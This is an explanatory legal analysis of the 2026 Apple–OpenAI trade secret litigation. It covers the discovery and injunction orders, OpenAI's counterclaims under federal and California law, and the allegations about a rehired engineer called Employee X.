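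OpenAI's statement that it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets helps it on one part of the test and hurts it on another. If this is true, Apple faces little harm, since OpenAI cannot misuse what it does not have. But an injunction against using the secrets would then place almost no burden on OpenAI, which tips the balance of hardships toward Apple. The inspections, however, would burden OpenAI whether or not it had done anything wrong.

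When courts weigh the public interest, they consider both the protection of trade secrets and workers' freedom to change jobs. An order that restricts the use of certain information but leaves everyone in their jobs interferes little with that freedom.

The Ninth Circuit also allows an injunction when the plaintiff raises only "serious questions" about the merits, as long as the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor and the requirements on irreparable harm and the public interest are met. A judge in San Jose can therefore grant an injunction without being convinced that the plaintiff will probably win.

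### The discovery order of 13 October

Davila first ruled on Apple's separate August motion for expedited discovery. In federal court, discovery normally can't begin until the parties have met to plan it. A judge can allow it sooner for good cause, meaning that the need for early evidence outweighs the burden on the other side.

On 13 October Davila granted Apple's motion in part. According to Bot Mutiny, he ordered the defendants to hand over:

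- the forensic images they had already collected (a forensic image is an exact copy of a device's storage, made so that experts can examine what was on it);
- the checklists, guides, scripts and similar documents that OpenAI used to interview Apple employees for its consumer hardware group, including robotics;
- all conversations between Liu and Peng on LINE since 1 January 2026.

The defendants had 14 days to respond, or five days for anything they had already collected for the case.

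Davila also let Apple depose Liu, Tan and Peng, which meant its lawyers could question them under oath before trial. Apple had to do so within 30 days of receiving all the responses. He refused to allow a deposition of a fourth person for the time being. He allowed Apple to seek a deposition of OpenAI and io as companies, which must choose people to testify for them. One topic was the roles and responsibilities of Tan, Liu, Peng and a person whose name the court redacted. The answers could help Apple link what individual employees did to what OpenAI as a company knew or wanted, which is a weak part of its case.

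Davila did not grant Apple's request for "all documents" on OpenAI's research into metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer hardware, saying that such requests belonged in ordinary discovery. The decision hurt Apple, whose public evidence about the metal finish is thin, but granting the request would have given a competitor access to much of OpenAI's hardware research before Apple had proved anything.

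Davila also put off every request that relied on the term "Apple Originated Information", which he called "amorphous as currently defined", and gave Apple five days to discuss the term with the defendants and propose a narrower definition. The defendants had complained that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files. Davila found that argument "not entirely frivolous", but said it did not account for the preliminary list of trade secrets Apple had already given them. OpenAI's complaint that Apple has not identified its secrets is therefore weaker than Apple's public filings alone would suggest, though a preliminary list may still be too vague for trial.

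### Why the judge called Apple's concerns "well-taken"

Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* highlighted Davila's remark that Apple's concerns about preserving some of the evidence were "well-taken". The remark was narrower than saying he believed the accusation that evidence had been destroyed, though a reader could easily take it that way after the August headlines.

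Apple had argued that it might lose logs and metadata, which record details such as when someone opened or copied a file. Ordinary use of a computer can accidentally overwrite these records. Liu's alleged advice to Peng in June made the concern more pressing. According to Apple's expert, Liu told her to have Apple devices "restored" and then start using them more, which could overwrite any remaining traces.

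The defendants responded that Apple did not argue that Liu or Peng had deleted or restored anything. Their expert reported no evidence that Liu had used a purported trade secret file with any AI platform. If that is right, it weakens Apple's warning that an AI system might have learned from the schematic, but it does not settle whether Liu ran the schematic through ordinary simulation software, as Apple's expert concluded.

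Davila declined to choose between the experts at that stage. He noted that courts have accepted a risk of destruction as support for good cause, and Apple needed to show only such a risk to get the records early.

### The hearing of 14 October

The court had first scheduled the injunction hearing for 1 October, but it took place on 14 October, the day after the discovery order. Davila had canceled oral argument on the discovery motion, also set for 14 October, because he could decide it from the written filings. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple, OpenAI Head to Court in High-Stakes AI Trade Secret Fight* (2026), a Bloomberg report, that left Apple's request for an injunction and OpenAI's motion to dismiss on the agenda.

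Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, according to Bloomberg's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (Claims Journal, 2026). He was less receptive to Apple's proposed forensic inspection of every device and repository that contained its trade secrets, which he said sounded like a "huge ask".

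Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, responded that Apple would limit the inspections to a small number of its former employees. He said OpenAI did not have "400 bad apples", only "a few", and it knew who they were. Narrowing the request made it easier to grant, but the remark fits poorly with Apple's claim of misappropriation "at the organizational level". OpenAI will probably remind a jury of it. Apple can answer that a few people are enough if they run the hardware program, as Tan does.

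OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues. *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026), citing Bloomberg, described the agreement as voluntary. OpenAI also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Fourteen is a small fraction of the more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI. It also equals the 11 additional people Apple mentioned in August plus Liu, Tan and Peng, though this may be a coincidence.

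AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets it seemingly admits* (2026) interpreted the offer as an attempt to limit the damage after the judge's remark. That probably explains the timing, since OpenAI had opposed the motion for more than two months. But the headline goes too far in suggesting an admission, because a company can promise not to use secrets without conceding that it has any. OpenAI had also agreed to much the same promise before Apple filed the motion.

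### The order of 16 October

When OpenAI countersued in November, Apple said that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information" (Ars Technica, quoted in Tsai, 2026, *OpenAI Countersues Apple*). Reports from mid-October describe only a promise. Both descriptions are accurate, because the promise became an order two days after the hearing.

According to the Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), Apple and all the defendants signed a joint stipulation on 15 October, a written agreement that they submitted to the court. Davila granted it on 16 October, making its terms a court order, and declared Apple's motion for a preliminary injunction moot, meaning he no longer needed to decide it. The order is number 188 on the court's docket.

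The table compares its terms with Apple's original demands.

| Apple's demand | OpenAI's answer before the motion | Order of 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| Stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information | Accepted | The defendants may not access or use Apple's confidential or trade secret information. |
| Halt ongoing use or disclosure | Accepted | The defendants may not use or disclose it. |
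| Preserve all evidence | Accepted | The defendants must preserve relevant evidence. |
| Allow forensic inspections | No agreement | The defendants have 14 days to let Apple's expert inspect images of any employee device or account containing Apple information. |
| Search OpenAI's systems | No agreement | Not among the terms that The Dispute Index lists. |

The inspections were therefore Apple's main substantive gain. Its expert can examine the images directly, whereas Apple had previously relied on traces left on its own laptops and servers. The ban on use covers "confidential" information as well as trade secrets, so OpenAI cannot excuse a breach just by showing that a particular file is not legally a trade secret.

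Apple also gained a way to enforce OpenAI's commitments. If OpenAI violates the court order, Apple can ask the judge to hold it in contempt, which can lead to fines, whereas if OpenAI had broken a private promise, Apple would first have had to ask for an injunction. Contempt is hard to prove because the violation has to be clear and the order has to be specific about what it forbids. Disagreement over what counts as Apple's confidential information could therefore be an obstacle, as it was in the discovery dispute.

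Apple's November statement leaves out OpenAI's consent. The words "stop using" also suggest the judge had found that OpenAI was using Apple's information, but he had made no such finding.

### What the order means for the trial

OpenAI was already subject to an injunction, granted over its objection, in a trademark case brought by iyO, a wearable technology company. In April 2026, Judge Trina Thompson of the same federal district barred OpenAI from using the name "io" for AI devices after concluding that iyO was likely to prove infringement, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026).

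In June 2025, Thompson had issued a temporary restraining order, a shorter emergency injunction, in the same case. iyO tried to enforce it the following month by asking the court to hold the defendants in contempt, according to the case history in the court's April 2026 order (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The court held a hearing in September and denied the request.

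The order in Apple's case contains no estimate of who is likely to win, because Davila only had to approve what the parties had agreed. His "highly likely" remark at the hearing is better evidence of his thinking, since he would not have made it if he thought Apple's case was baseless. But he could have been relying heavily on the balance of hardships, given how little OpenAI said it would lose, and he never issued an opinion explaining how he weighed the four parts of the test. Judges also sometimes change their minds between a hearing and a written ruling.

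Both sides had reasons to settle the motion this way. OpenAI avoided a written finding that it had probably misappropriated trade secrets, which would have been especially unwelcome as it prepared to go public. But it gave up its best chance of an early appeal, since a party can usually appeal a contested injunction immediately but not an order it agreed to. Apple got its restrictions and inspections quickly, without the risk that Davila would refuse the "huge ask". It still has to prove every element of its claims at trial, where it is also seeking a permanent injunction under the DTSA, as JURIST notes.

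Discovery continued after the October agreement. The court ordered OpenAI to tell Apple more about OpenAI's recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026), published on 28 October, the day Davila set the trial date. These orders all served Apple's claims, the only ones in the case at that point. Because discovery must be relevant to the claims and defenses in a case, OpenAI's counterclaims give it grounds to demand evidence from Apple on subjects that Apple's suit did not raise.

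## What OpenAI filed on 27 November 2026

OpenAI filed its counterclaims on the day after Thanksgiving, six weeks after it consented to the October order. *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the filing is 81 pages long and contains 12 counterclaims. Pritchard is the only source for both numbers, as the AFP report in Gulf News gives neither. Apple's complaint made six claims in 41 pages.

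Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets*, names three kinds of claim: trade secret theft under federal law, interference with contracts, and unfair competition under California law. None of the reports explains how these make up twelve counterclaims. Lawyers often plead a separate claim for each contract or group of secrets, which could account for many of them. Faisal may also have left out a kind of claim. Pritchard writes that OpenAI accuses Apple of reading a former engineer's iMessages, and both federal and California law restrict unauthorized access to private messages, but no report says that OpenAI is suing under those laws.

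### OpenAI's theory and its claims

OpenAI's lawyers accuse Apple of using its "size and wealth to forestall competition" as OpenAI prepares its first devices. In a Bloomberg passage that Tsai reproduces, they say Apple unlawfully pressured vendors and used "expansive employment restraints" to keep engineers away from OpenAI.

The theory fits the supplier claim best, because a supplier will fear a customer's threat to leave only if that customer is big. It fits the trade secret claim worst, because a company of any size could obtain a rival's files by rehiring someone. OpenAI will have to prove that Apple did so, regardless of what a jury thinks of Apple's power.

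No report mentions a claim under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, though language like this might have suggested one. To prove monopolization, OpenAI would have to define a market, show that Apple has monopoly power in it and show that Apple's conduct harmed competition as a whole. Proving this would be slow and expensive, especially for a company that has not yet sold a device. A claim under California's Unfair Competition Law requires less proof, but the remedies are more limited.

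OpenAI's lawyers also wrote with reporters in mind, opening with a comparison of Apple to the Hotel California of the Eagles song, which guests can never leave. Shultz (2026), in *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*, treats the passage as an example of a court filing that is basically a press release. Shultz finds the general premise about Apple's treatment of departing staff believable, but finds OpenAI's defense of Tan and Liu unpersuasive.

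On the day of the filing, Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reported that the damages or remedies OpenAI seeks were "not immediately known", and reports from the following days don't give them either. The kinds of claim it filed allow it to seek damages and an injunction for misappropriation, and damages for interference, including punitive damages if it proves malice, oppression or fraud.

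The table matches each main accusation with the law that fits it best. The matches are partly inferred, because the reports list the accusations and the kinds of claim separately.

| What OpenAI alleges | Law | What OpenAI must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Apple got secrets about OpenAI's devices through an employee it rehired. | Defend Trade Secrets Act | The material included trade secrets. Apple acquired, disclosed or used them when it knew or should have known that someone had obtained them improperly. This caused or threatened harm. |
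| Apple threatened suppliers that work for both companies. | California law on interference with contracts | OpenAI had a valid contract with a supplier. Apple knew about it and deliberately disrupted it. OpenAI lost money as a result. |
| Apple's employment practices trap people who leave for rivals. | Unfair Competition Law | The practices are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. OpenAI itself lost money or property because of them. |

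The supplier accusation could also support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. If OpenAI expected to do business with a supplier but had no contract yet, it would have to meet a stricter test for interference. In Della Penna v. Toyota Motor Sales (1995), the California Supreme Court held that the plaintiff in such a case must show that the defendant's conduct was wrongful apart from the interference itself. The court did not want ordinary competition for suppliers and customers to become grounds for a lawsuit.

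### The Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three.

The "unlawful" branch of the UCL lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of another law. The obvious choice for OpenAI is section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, which voids most contracts that restrain people from working in a lawful profession. This is why non-compete agreements are, as The Next Web puts it, "largely unenforceable" in California. OpenAI would have to show that Apple's own terms violate section 16600 or another law.

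The "unfair" branch covers some conduct that breaks no other law. In Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular (1999), the California Supreme Court narrowed this branch for suits between competitors. The conduct must threaten an early-stage antitrust violation, violate the policy or spirit of the antitrust laws, or otherwise significantly threaten or harm competition.

Apple has lost under this branch before. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued it in the same federal district over App Store rules. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims but found that Apple acted unfairly by stopping app developers from telling customers about other ways to pay. She barred Apple from enforcing those rules, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2023. So a plaintiff can fail to prove an antitrust violation and still win under the UCL. But Gonzalez Rogers ruled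 after a full trial, with evidence about how the rules affected consumers, and OpenAI will need comparable evidence about suppliers or the job market for engineers.

The "fraudulent" branch covers practices likely to deceive the public. It looks like the least useful of the three for OpenAI. Even if Apple misled its own employees about what would happen to their personal accounts, it did not mislead OpenAI, and federal judges in California have often required that a company suing under this branch was itself deceived and relied on the deception.

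OpenAI would also need standing to sue under the UCL. Until 2004, almost anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the general public. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. Harm to an engineer who was afraid to leave Apple therefore isn't enough. OpenAI would have to show its own losses, such as extra recruiting costs or a higher bill from a supplier that rearranged its production.

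A private plaintiff who wins under the UCL can get an injunction and restitution, but not damages. Restitution returns money or property that the defendant took from the plaintiff. In Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin (2003), Korea Supply stood to earn a commission of more than $30 million if South Korea bought radar equipment from the manufacturer it represented. It alleged that a competitor won the contract with bribes and sexual favors. The California Supreme Court held that Korea Supply could not recover the commission under the UCL because it had never owned that money, but let it pursue the same loss through an interference claim.

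The court reasoned that the legislature had designed the UCL as a quick way to stop wrongful practices, in which plaintiffs have little to prove. If they could also collect damages under it, they would have no reason to bring an ordinary tort claim and prove its stricter elements.

OpenAI's lost profits on a delayed device would resemble Korea Supply's lost commission, so OpenAI would have to recover them through its interference claim. Restitution is unlikely to be worth much, because no report describes money or property that OpenAI gave Apple and could reclaim. In practice, the remedy OpenAI could get under the UCL is an injunction, which Davila would decide, not the jury. For a company about to start manufacturing, an order that stopped Apple from pressuring suppliers could be worth more than damages paid years later.

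### Overlap with trade secret law

Courts have held that California's trade secrets act displaces other state-law claims based on the same facts as an alleged misappropriation. In the leading case, K.C. Multimedia v. Bank of America Technology & Operations (2009), a state appeals court threw out claims for interference, breach of confidence and unfair competition because each rested on the alleged theft of trade secrets. The act exempts breach of contract claims.

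The rule stops plaintiffs from getting around the definition of a trade secret. Without it, a company that had failed to protect its information could still sue over the theft by calling it unfair competition. Several federal judges in Northern California apply the rule even to confidential information that does not qualify as a trade secret, as Judge Lucy Koh did in SunPower v. SolarCity (2012).

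A state law can't displace a federal claim, so OpenAI's claims under the DTSA aren't at risk. Neither are Apple's, which are all either federal or for breach of contract. But OpenAI also added claims for interference and unfair competition, which a state law could displace.

Those claims are in danger if they depend on the secret files. Without the files, OpenAI could still complain that Apple threatened a supplier, or that Apple's contracts discourage engineers from leaving. But suppose one of the twelve counterclaims alleges that Apple interfered with the returning employee's confidentiality agreement by encouraging him to bring documents. It would have no basis without the documents, and Davila would probably dismiss it.

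OpenAI will likely answer that its state-law claims concern coercion of suppliers and restraints on workers, and that it would have those claims even if nobody had taken any files. This is analysis, as no reported brief makes the argument. That answer should save most of the supplier claim. The difficult part is the allegation, reported by Gulf News, that Apple demanded that suppliers identify their OpenAI projects and the employees assigned to them. Those demands fall outside the rule if OpenAI describes them as intimidation, but if it describes them as a way of extracting confidential information, Apple can argue that they belong under trade secret law.

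### Protection for filing a lawsuit

In a passage of the filing that Inquisitr quotes, OpenAI describes Apple's practices as "a trap that can be sprung" whenever Apple wants to hold back a possible rival. Apple allegedly springs the trap by accusing people of theft and suing them. That creates a legal problem for OpenAI, because the law broadly protects companies from liability for going to court.

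Part of the protection comes from the First Amendment right to petition the government, which includes the courts. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, a company is generally not liable for filing a lawsuit, even if it hopes the suit will hurt a competitor. The exception is a "sham" suit, which the Supreme Court defined in Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures (1993) as one that is so baseless that no reasonable litigant could expect to win, and that was filed to harm a competitor through the litigation process itself. A court considers the motive only if the suit is baseless.

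In August OpenAI called Apple's case "baseless and pretextual", Claims Journal reported, and the two adjectives closely match those two conditions. The first is now very hard for OpenAI to meet, because Davila said in October that he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. A judge would be unlikely to say that about a case no reasonable company could expect to win.

California also has a litigation privilege, which protects statements made in connection with a lawsuit from almost every kind of tort claim. In Rubin v. Green (1993), the state's supreme court applied it to unfair competition claims. It can also cover letters and conversations before a suit, if the speaker was seriously considering litigation in good faith. This could matter for the supplier claim, because Apple had reason to question suppliers before it sued. It alleges that someone tricked one of them into using Apple's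 metal-finishing process for OpenAI. The privilege might protect a warning about the supplier's confidentiality agreement, but it would be much less likely to protect a threat to cut orders unless the supplier stopped working with a rival.

OpenAI will probably respond that it is suing over what Apple did outside court, though this too is analysis. Apple wrote its employment terms and set its policy on personal accounts long before July, and a threat to withdraw business is commercial pressure. OpenAI could also cite Kimmel v. Goland (1990), in which the California Supreme Court held that the privilege protects communications but not the secret taping of phone calls, even to gather evidence. If Apple read a former employee's private messages without authorization, it could not rely on the privilege just because it later quoted them in a complaint.

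This response preserves the claims but reduces the damages OpenAI could recover. OpenAI would have trouble recovering the cost of defending Apple's suit, or compensation for any harm the suit did to its reputation or hiring. It would need to show losses from the contracts, policies or threats themselves.

### Why OpenAI dropped its motion to dismiss

OpenAI withdrew its motion to dismiss Apple's complaint on the same day and gave no reason, according to Gulf News. Davila had not yet ruled on the motion.

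OpenAI may have withdrawn its motion to dismiss simply because it was filing counterclaims, though it may well also have expected to lose, given the Quintara decision and the judge's remarks. Under the federal rules, a defendant has to put its counterclaims in a pleading, normally its answer to the complaint, and a motion to dismiss is not a pleading. The defendant can put off its answer while such a motion is pending, but once it has answered, the motion has little purpose left. Shultz reports that Tan and Liu deny many of Apple's allegations in the same document, which suggests that OpenAI combined an answer with its counterclaims. If so, part of the 81 pages consists of replies to Apple's complaint.

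Despite withdrawing the motion, OpenAI can still argue that Apple has failed to state a valid claim, either in a motion for judgment on the pleadings (a similar request made after both sides have filed their pleadings) or at trial. It lost the chance to end the case early and avoid discovery, and by November it was already handing over evidence under the October orders.

### Apple's reply and the next deadline

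An Apple spokesperson called the counterclaims "a transparent attempt to distract from the substance of Apple's lawsuit". The spokesperson said the case is about OpenAI employees deliberately taking and using Apple's information, "not about inadvertent retention of Apple information".

The second remark is more useful because Apple uses it to answer OpenAI's argument about personal accounts, saying that it did not sue over files an engineer accidentally left on a phone. That fits its evidence about Liu, who allegedly downloaded documents after he had left. But Apple's statement does not mention suppliers or the rehired employee. Inquisitr writes that Apple "denies the counterclaims", which goes further than the words it quotes.

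The federal rules allow 21 days to answer a counterclaim, so Apple's formal answer is due on 18 December 2026 unless the two sides agree to extend the deadline. As of 5 December, no outlet had reported an answer.

Apple may instead file a motion to dismiss some or all of the counterclaims, which would postpone its answer to them until Davila rules. Apple would probably first raise the arguments about displacement and protected litigation in that motion. For state-law claims that arise from the lawsuit itself, Apple could also use California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets a defendant ask a judge to strike claims that target its use of the courts. If an anti-SLAPP motion succeeded, OpenAI would normally have to pay Apple's legal fees for it.

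If Apple argues that OpenAI has not identified its trade secrets precisely enough, OpenAI can quote the August brief in which Apple relied on Quintara to defend its own complaint.

The court's local rules generally require at least 35 days between a motion and its hearing, so a motion filed on 18 December would not be heard before 22 January 2027. That would leave about six months until the trial on 19 July. Davila chose the trial date when Apple's claims were the only ones in the case. He could keep the date and try all the claims together, postpone the trial, or order a separate trial for some of the counterclaims. According to Shultz, OpenAI accuses Apple's lawyers of trying to delay discovery about the rehired employee. Any such delay would leave less time to prepare that claim for July.

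## The claim that a returning employee took device secrets to Apple

OpenAI's trade secret counterclaim centers on one man, whom its lawyers call Employee X. He left Apple for OpenAI, stayed for six months and went back to Apple in June 2026. The public copy of OpenAI's first filing about him, made in October, omits his name.

### OpenAI's account

He spent six months at OpenAI, so he arrived around December 2025, shortly before Liu made the same move. OpenAI says he had access to specific information about a new device and to its roadmap for later hardware, according to Reuters. OpenAI alleges that he sent himself confidential documents in the days before he left. Some went out just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, his last day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026).

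OpenAI says he took detailed images of the unreleased device, along with project files and information about suppliers. Other documents allegedly covered how OpenAI engineers and manufactures the device, the cosmetic standards its finishes must meet, and how parts are coated and sealed.

Faisal reports that OpenAI alleges Employee X presented its hardware plans to senior Apple staff in July "at Apple's request". OpenAI had said in October that the audience included Apple's vice president of operations in Asia.

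OpenAI also suggests that stealing the documents "may have been his reason for joining OpenAI in the first place". It bases this on the timing, which is weak evidence. If he sent himself files in his last week, he had probably decided by then to keep them, but that is little evidence of what he planned six months earlier. The suggestion would also do Apple limited damage unless someone at Apple had sent him to OpenAI or knew of his plan, and Reuters and Shultz quote no such allegation from the filing.

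### From October to November

OpenAI told the court that it discovered the transfers through "a recent and ongoing forensic investigation arising from this lawsuit". It made the accusation public on 14 October, the day of the injunction hearing. (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device* (2026) dates the filing to the day before, but Law360 and Bot Mutiny both give the 14th.)

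In October OpenAI counted more than a hundred confidential files, and in November it wrote of "dozens of OpenAI documents". Both figures could be right, since a hundred is about eight dozen and a single document can be spread over many files if, say, each photograph of a prototype is saved separately. OpenAI may also have counted everything confidential in October and only what it considers most sensitive in November. But after six more weeks of investigation, OpenAI gave a vaguer number that sounds smaller, and Apple will surely ask why. The answer affects OpenAI's credibility more than its legal claim, since a single stolen trade secret is enough for liability.

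In its October accusation, OpenAI had already written that it understood a presentation had taken place, and The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI said it had happened months earlier. By November, OpenAI was giving the month and, more importantly, alleging that Apple had asked for the presentation.

According to Faisal, OpenAI also now says the documents went to personal phone numbers, whereas in October it said they went to personal accounts. Messaging accounts can use phone numbers as addresses, so both statements may describe the same transfers. But if any of the numbers belonged to someone else, Employee X would also have disclosed the documents to that person.

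In October OpenAI tried to show that Apple was using its information. "Armed with that information," it wrote, Apple was "making a new push into AI-enabled products", and it cited Apple's new smart home line, including the HomeView, which Apple had released that week. This is poor evidence because hardware usually takes well over a year to develop, so Apple must have designed most of the HomeView before any presentation in July. Products that Apple has not yet finished would be a better place to look for evidence.

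### Apple's answers

In a filing on the same day as OpenAI's, Apple said that OpenAI first raised the matter at 2 p.m. on Friday 9 October and that Apple began investigating that afternoon. Apple said it told OpenAI on Monday that the search had found no confidential OpenAI information, and asked for details so it could search in other ways. According to Apple, OpenAI did not respond and went to court without notice. Apple said it would continue to work with OpenAI on the investigation, but called the matter unrelated to its own suit.

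OpenAI says it had received no assurance that Apple did not have or use the material. Both accounts can be true, because a statement that the material has not been found is not an assurance that Apple doesn't have it.

Apple's search ran from Friday afternoon to Monday, so it can't have been exhaustive. If the files were on Employee X's own phone, a search of Apple's servers would have missed them. But a presentation to senior staff should have left a calendar entry or a set of slides at Apple. The Express Tribune reports that Apple had found no evidence to support OpenAI's allegations. That statement is broad enough to cover the presentation, but it describes only what Apple had found so far.

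By 27 November Apple's position had changed. It now denied using the rehired employee to obtain OpenAI's confidential information, according to Reuters. That is a firmer denial of wrongdoing by Apple, but it leaves open whether the man kept any files. Apple may have changed its wording because of something it learned in the previous six weeks. A simpler explanation is that Apple was responding to OpenAI, which had just accused it of requesting the presentation.

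### Were the files trade secrets?

The DTSA's definition of a trade secret includes plans, designs and prototypes, so much of the information OpenAI describes could qualify. OpenAI still has to show that each item was secret. Apple may already have known some of the supplier information, because the companies share suppliers. Some of the product plans had also leaked. TechCrunch reported on 14 July that OpenAI's first device would be a screenless speaker that can move. If Employee X told Apple only those details, and did so after the article appeared, he disclosed nothing secret. Test results and manufacturing tolerances are much less likely to have reached the press.

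OpenAI takes a particular risk by suing over its documents on cosmetic finishes. Apple alleges that OpenAI had a supplier carry out Apple's metal-finishing process, and in October Davila refused Apple's request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes. The countersuit makes at least OpenAI's finish standards relevant, and Apple's lawyers will want to compare them with Apple's process. Only the owner of a trade secret can sue under the DTSA, so if the standards turned out to describe Apple's process, OpenAI would lose that part of its claim and give Apple the evidence it currently lacks.

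OpenAI must also prove that it took reasonable measures to protect the files. Little is public about its security. By OpenAI's account, an employee sent himself many confidential files, and the company raised this with Apple only four months later, after Apple's lawsuit had led it to investigate. That does not defeat the claim, because a company can take sensible precautions and still lose files to an insider with legitimate access. Signed confidentiality terms and limits on who could open the files would probably be enough.

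Apple could also argue that Employee X did not acquire the files improperly, because he was allowed to see them at work. OpenAI would answer that the statute's definition of improper means includes breach of a duty of secrecy, and that he breached his duty by sending files to a personal account. This answer should succeed if his contract or OpenAI's policies prohibited such transfers. It would be weaker if OpenAI let its engineers use their own phones for work, for example to exchange photographs with factories in Asia.

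The apparent link to Singapore probably doesn't prevent the DTSA from applying. Congress extended the law to acts abroad when the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, and Apple is an American company. The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in Motorola Solutions v. Hytera (2024) that this extension covers private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. Its decisions do not bind Davila, but he would have to take the reasoning seriously.

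### Why the July presentation matters most

Employee X allegedly took the files while he worked for OpenAI. Apple isn't liable for that merely because it rehired him. If the files stayed on his phone and nobody at Apple knew about them, OpenAI might have a good claim against him and almost none against Apple.

The alleged presentation would connect Apple to the secrets. The employee was working for Apple again by then, and employers are generally responsible for wrongs that employees commit as part of their jobs. Some federal judges in California have applied that principle to trade secrets. OpenAI could also argue that Apple itself acquired the information, because its senior staff heard the presentation.

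The presentation would also help prove what Apple knew. An executive who hears about a competitor's unreleased hardware from someone who worked there a few weeks earlier has good reason to suspect the information is confidential. If Apple asked for the briefing, it could not easily argue that he volunteered the information. Apple says it has policies to keep new employees from using a former employer's confidential information. Those policies would help Apple if he ignored them on his own initiative, but not much if senior staff asked him to break them.

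The timing of the presentation could make matters worse for Apple. Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July, accusing it of extracting secrets from former Apple staff. The reports do not give the exact day of the presentation, but if it came later that month, Apple's leaders listened to OpenAI's plans just after making that accusation.

The claim depends largely on what the employee told Apple. He could have described OpenAI's working culture or speculated about the market without revealing a secret. Judge Lin's June ruling in the xAI case, which OpenAI can cite to defend Tan's interviews, would also help Apple if its staff only asked about his past work. But if Apple asked for OpenAI's unreleased hardware plans, almost any informative answer would include confidential information. The same is true of Tan's alleged question to a job candidate about the plan for an unannounced Apple product.

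OpenAI has to prove separately what the employee took and what he told Apple. He could have kept the files and given a presentation that used none of them. He could also have disclosed a secret design by describing it from memory, so OpenAI would not have to prove that he showed Apple any of the files.

It is also unclear how OpenAI knows about a meeting inside Apple. OpenAI might have found messages about it during its forensic investigation, or heard from someone who was there. If the source is a current Apple employee, Apple will want to know who it is and what else they have told OpenAI.

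### Comparison with the evidence against Liu

Law360 called the two companies' allegations "nearly identical". The basic story is the same in both, but the evidence is strong in different places.

| | Apple's case against Liu | OpenAI's case about Employee X |
|---|---|---|
| When he allegedly took files | Mostly after leaving Apple | In his last days at OpenAI |
| How many | Dozens of files, one of them over a thousand pages long | More than a hundred files (October) or dozens of documents (November) |
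| Evidence of taking | Apple's server logs, the laptop he kept and his own messages | OpenAI's forensic investigation, with no messages from him quoted in reports |
| Alleged use or disclosure | He ran a confidential schematic through simulation software | He presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff |
| Link to the new employer | Others at OpenAI allegedly knew he still had access | Apple allegedly asked for the presentation |
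| Main answer | Former colleagues at Apple wanted his help | Apple found no OpenAI information and denies using him to get any |

Apple has better evidence that Liu took files and knew he shouldn't have. He joked about getting into the network storage after he had left, when he apparently had no right to access it. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Releases Records Disputing Apple’s Trade-Secret Account* points out that the messages OpenAI published also show Liu knew a work device was still connected to his personal iCloud account. He asked a colleague to sign it out of iMessage because information from his new employer might appear, so he understood that a linked account could expose one company's secrets to another. OpenAI has not published anything comparable in Employee X's own words.

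If true, OpenAI's allegation does more to implicate the new employer than Apple's does. Apple has to argue that the actions of an engineer and his colleagues implicate OpenAI as a company, whereas OpenAI says senior Apple staff asked for its plans and heard them in person. But this part of OpenAI's account has the least public evidence.

Apple alleges that Liu, by then at OpenAI, told Peng to take specific files and data from Apple, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI appears to lack similar evidence about recruitment. Reports of its filing don't describe anyone at Apple telling Employee X to take files before he left OpenAI.

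Apple also alleges a wider pattern in which at least 11 more former employees kept or used Apple's information. OpenAI needs only one employee's case to win its claim, but that case alone would not show a similar pattern by Apple.

### The same arguments in both directions

The federal rules allow a party to take inconsistent positions in the same case, so neither company has to give up a defense to sue. But one jury may hear both claims, which would make inconsistent positions difficult to argue.

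OpenAI has the greater difficulty. It says of Employee X's transfers to himself that "There is no explanation for this other than the obvious one", meaning that he intended to use the documents at Apple. But Apple accuses Tan of emailing himself information about Apple before he left, as Shultz notes, and Apple can quote OpenAI's sentence to the jury. To argue that self-sent files prove bad intent only in Employee X's case, OpenAI would need to show a real difference between the two cases, perhaps in what the files contained or in whether the employer permitted such transfers.

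OpenAI's criticism of Apple's security creates a similar problem. If Apple lost its trade secret protection through "sloppy procedures," Apple can argue that OpenAI lost its own by missing the transfers for months. OpenAI would be safer arguing only that Apple's carelessness explains how Liu came to have certain files, but that would do less damage to Apple's claim.

OpenAI has a better reply on Liu's contact with his old team. Apple employees asked him for help after he left, while OpenAI describes no such requests to Employee X. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain the downloads from network storage that nobody in the published messages requested.

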